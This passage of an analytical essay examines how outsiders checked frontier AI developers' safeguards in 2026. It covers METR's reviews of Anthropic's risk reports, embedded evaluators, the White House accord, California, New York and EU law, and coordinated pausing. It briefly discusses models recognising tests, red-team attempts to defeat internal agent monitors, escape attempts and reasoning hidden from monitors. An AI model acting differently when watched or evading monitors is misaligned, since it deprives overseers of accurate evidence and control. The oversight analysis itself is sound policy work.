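Reporting can do less about untested assumptions. A company that lists its assumptions and when each was last checked will probably catch some errors sooner. But a completely honest report written on 10 July 2026 would still have described OpenAI's agents as isolated, because OpenAI believed they were. Evaluation awareness is a similar problem. A company can disclose that its models recognise tests, but it needs better tests to find out how they behave when they don't recognise one. OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty in December, when it said it wants its models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test".

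A developer that judges its own safeguards benefits from finding them sufficient, and publishing a report doesn't change that. Fuller disclosure makes a biased decision easier to catch afterwards, and a company that expects this may be more careful. But when the evidence is mixed, the people weighing it still work for the company that wants to release the model, unless someone else has the power to decide.

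## Can outsiders check the evidence or enforce a stop?

Outsiders examined some of the companies' evidence in 2026, sometimes in a few weeks of testing and sometimes while working inside the company, but no outsider decided when any of that year's stops should end. The value of such a check depends on who chooses the checker, what the checker can see, whether it tests the safeguards or only reads the developer's account of them, whether it may publish its findings, and whether it can enforce a stop.

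### Testing and review by invitation

Most outside checks begin when a developer invites them. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement because it has no legal power to make a company hand one over. It attacks the safeguards themselves, and the seven attacks it found on ChatGPT agent showed OpenAI weaknesses it could fix. That was more useful than an opinion on OpenAI's reasoning. But the Institute could not have blocked the release even if OpenAI had fixed nothing.

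METR sometimes attacks safeguards too. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October 2026, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These monitors are supposed to catch misbehavior by models that nobody outside the company has used yet.

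More often, METR reviews a developer's written reports. It published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For the first, METR received the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees. A reviewer with this access can find faults in the developer's argument but must trust most of the measurements.

### METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report

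Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests no longer showed its limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

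The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen it, and Anthropic would have had the same result. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

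METR also thought the survey might have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff in the title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model required a higher safety level, and in one table it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic asked the five people whose initial answers implied more risk to clarify what they meant, but didn't ask the people whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

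One of the five had never said so directly, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it also wrote an updated review without this criticism, but it recommends that people read the original review.

METR's broadest objection was to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate it thoroughly.

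METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible accounts of the model automating a dangerous field. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees and did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. It tested no safeguards, because Anthropic's argument relied on what the model could not do. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. The official review began on 6 March, and METR published it on 8 May. It does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

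### The reviews of the August report

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the next report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic again had a veto it did not use.

METR had much more access for its November review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A related METR analysis found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had criticized the February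 report for overlooking this possibility of a large acceleration without full automation.

Readers cannot check all of METR's reasoning. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had redacted a lot. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons may be true, but readers who want to know whether Anthropic crossed its threshold have to rely on METR's word.

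That is still better than relying on Anthropic's word alone, because METR doesn't earn money from the models. But METR's opinion did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis of where it stood.

Anthropic also chose its reviewer. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but had not done so for the August report when Zvi discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such a review would at least not depend on an invitation from the managers whose argument was under review.

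### Evaluators inside the company

A visiting reviewer sees mainly what the company provides. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as an employee, could look for evidence nobody thought to send. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, track decisions about those models and talk directly to staff. They might, for instance, ask an engineer whether a test environment was really isolated.

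Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI followed within days. He wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

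On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

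The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Architecture could matter for safety, since a change to it might let a model do more of its reasoning where a monitor cannot read it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

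Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. This restriction is important because Anthropic's most developed safeguards are those against biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

OpenAI was further behind. In October it was still finalising contracts with assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It had also just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, the evaluator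 will learn less, whatever its contract allows.

METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A reviewer limited to two days would have based its findings on the incomplete set.

By the time of Amodei's second essay on pacing, Zvi thought the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality". Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to what Amodei promised. They give METR no power over training or release, but Amodei had not promised any.

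### The White House accord and the planned standards body

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the accord's four commitments. Each company agrees to have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models, and an internal team with the authority to carry out those controls. An outside auditor evaluates whether the company has met both commitments, and a committee of independent directors oversees the team and considers the auditor's reports.

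An auditor could confirm all of this without finding out whether the safeguards are sufficient. A company could have the required structure, with a monitor, a team that runs it and a committee that meets every month, even if the monitor misses nine in ten escape attempts. Whether the audit would reveal this depends on how "robust" is defined, and the Cato Institute points out that the accord does not specify who defines it.

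Each company also picks its own auditor, which needs no government licence. Cato approves of having no licence requirement because licensing can make rules rigid and slow. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, might punish a company for breaking a public promise. But the accord does not specify penalties or whether a favourable audit protects a company from legal action.

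Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write some of the missing standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies are modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight.

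The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the companies hoped to launch the new body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. That would make it quite different from its model, FINRA, which a government agency supervises. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. If AI companies can leave the new body whenever they like, it will have trouble enforcing a rule that would stop one of them from making a major release.

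### Objections to outside checks

The most obvious objection is that a company should not pay its own auditor. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models and test its safeguards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation contract if it writes a harsh report. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

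Anthropic agrees that funding its own evaluator is not ideal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Evaluators can also be funded by donations. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for assessing risks, only access to models and free use of them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so an evaluator can pay for serious work without charging the companies it evaluates.

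METR refuses payment but still depends on the companies for access. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions in drafting and redacting the Hugging Face report, though they stood by their findings. But criticism does not always lead to an evaluator losing access. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and received much greater access in October.

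Another objection is that there are too few experts. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades.

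Evaluators can detect a common failure without reading every record. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incident records contain a serious problem. Six people who each read ten records chosen at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If only one record contains a problem, their chance of finding it is 6%, so a small team will probably miss a rare failure. The team must also choose the sample itself, because the company could easily steer it away from the bad records.

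Companies also object that outsiders may leak secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. This risk justifies limiting what evaluators can see or copy, but it hardly justifies letting companies control what evaluators conclude.

Finally, an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Anthropic has acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. If a company's own framework requires only that the risk be acceptable, an auditor checking compliance can confirm only that the company called it acceptable. METR's criticism of the 16-person survey shows that a reviewer can find important errors without an agreed standard. But it would be hard to order a company to stop because of such criticism,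 since METR agreed with the conclusion even though it found the argument inadequate.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to publish are the mildest outside control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require an independent audit or let the state block a model because its safeguards are weak.

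The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If operations are counted the way Jared Kaplan counted them, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not qualify, and Anthropic could have released them without the report the law requires for frontier models, though it publishes system cards anyway.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

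A law that makes a company follow its published framework also gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that this was a weaker alternative with no binding rules on internal use of models. Zvi argues that Anthropic has shown it will submit one document for the law and write another "for real".

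Having two documents lets a company promise the state a minimum and voluntarily aim higher. If the company risked a fine whenever it missed an ambitious goal, it might delete the goal. But the state can enforce only the minimum, and Anthropic can weaken the voluntary document, as it did when it dropped its pause pledge.

The EU provides for more outside assessment. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and how its safeguards work. It must also have independent evaluators assess the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The reports mostly stay confidential, though developers publish summaries where necessary.

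The duties behind the code began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to block a model covers only its access to the market, so it would be of little use against a model that attacks other computers while its developer is still training it in California.

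In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A government would also need the power to halt a training run to deal with dangers that arise during training.

Critics doubt that Anthropic wants it to be easy for the government to block a model. Calvin objected that a draft bill the company had shared with Congress would set an enormously high bar for doing so and would override significant parts of state law. Amodei has since written that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further.

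The American government can already impose something close to a ban. The Cato Institute cites export controls affecting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example, and warns that undefined powers invite abuse. If the government can stop a model without saying what would make the model's safeguards sufficient, the developer doesn't know what to prove, and officials can change their minds for reasons unrelated to safety. The same problem arises when a company promises to pause without stating the conditions for resuming.

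| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker? | What can it see? | Does it test safeguards? | Can it publish? | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer invites it | The model, and sometimes how its safeguards work | Yes | Some results appear in system cards | No |
| METR's review of the February report | Anthropic | The report and some internal evidence | No | Anthropic had a veto | No |
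| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | It has the access to do so | Yes, with narrow redactions | No |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | It checks that controls are in place | Not specified | No |
| Planned standards body | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| California's SB 53 | No checker required | The state gets summaries and incident reports | No | The developer publishes | No, but the state can seek penalties |
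| EU code and AI Act | The developer, though the Commission can also evaluate | A full report, and more on request | Yes | Mostly confidential | Yes, on the European market |

### Stopping several companies at once

Forcing one company to stop would still leave its rivals free to continue. To address this, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after studying the danger, putting safeguards in place and reaching agreed safety thresholds.

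A company that stops alone for six weeks can lose up to six weeks of its lead, but if all the leading companies stop together, their order stays roughly the same. A joint stop would also mean that companies lose less by testing honestly, because a company that found a danger in its own model would not be the only one to stop.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to arrange a pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to do so, or hire a shared auditor and agree that all of them would pause if any model failed its tests. Governments could also require the tests and the pauses by law.

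The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors that limit competition. If three companies agree to hold back their best models for six months, customers have fewer products to choose from, much as if the companies had formed a cartel. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The industry-wide limit on log-perplexity that Pachocki proposed could raise the same problem.

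A shared auditor would reduce the need for companies to exchange secrets, but the companies would still have agreed to be bound by its verdict. They could ask the authorities to approve a narrow agreement in advance, or Congress could exempt one from antitrust law. A legal duty to pause would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a bargain with each other. But Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he will leave it to them, according to CNBC.
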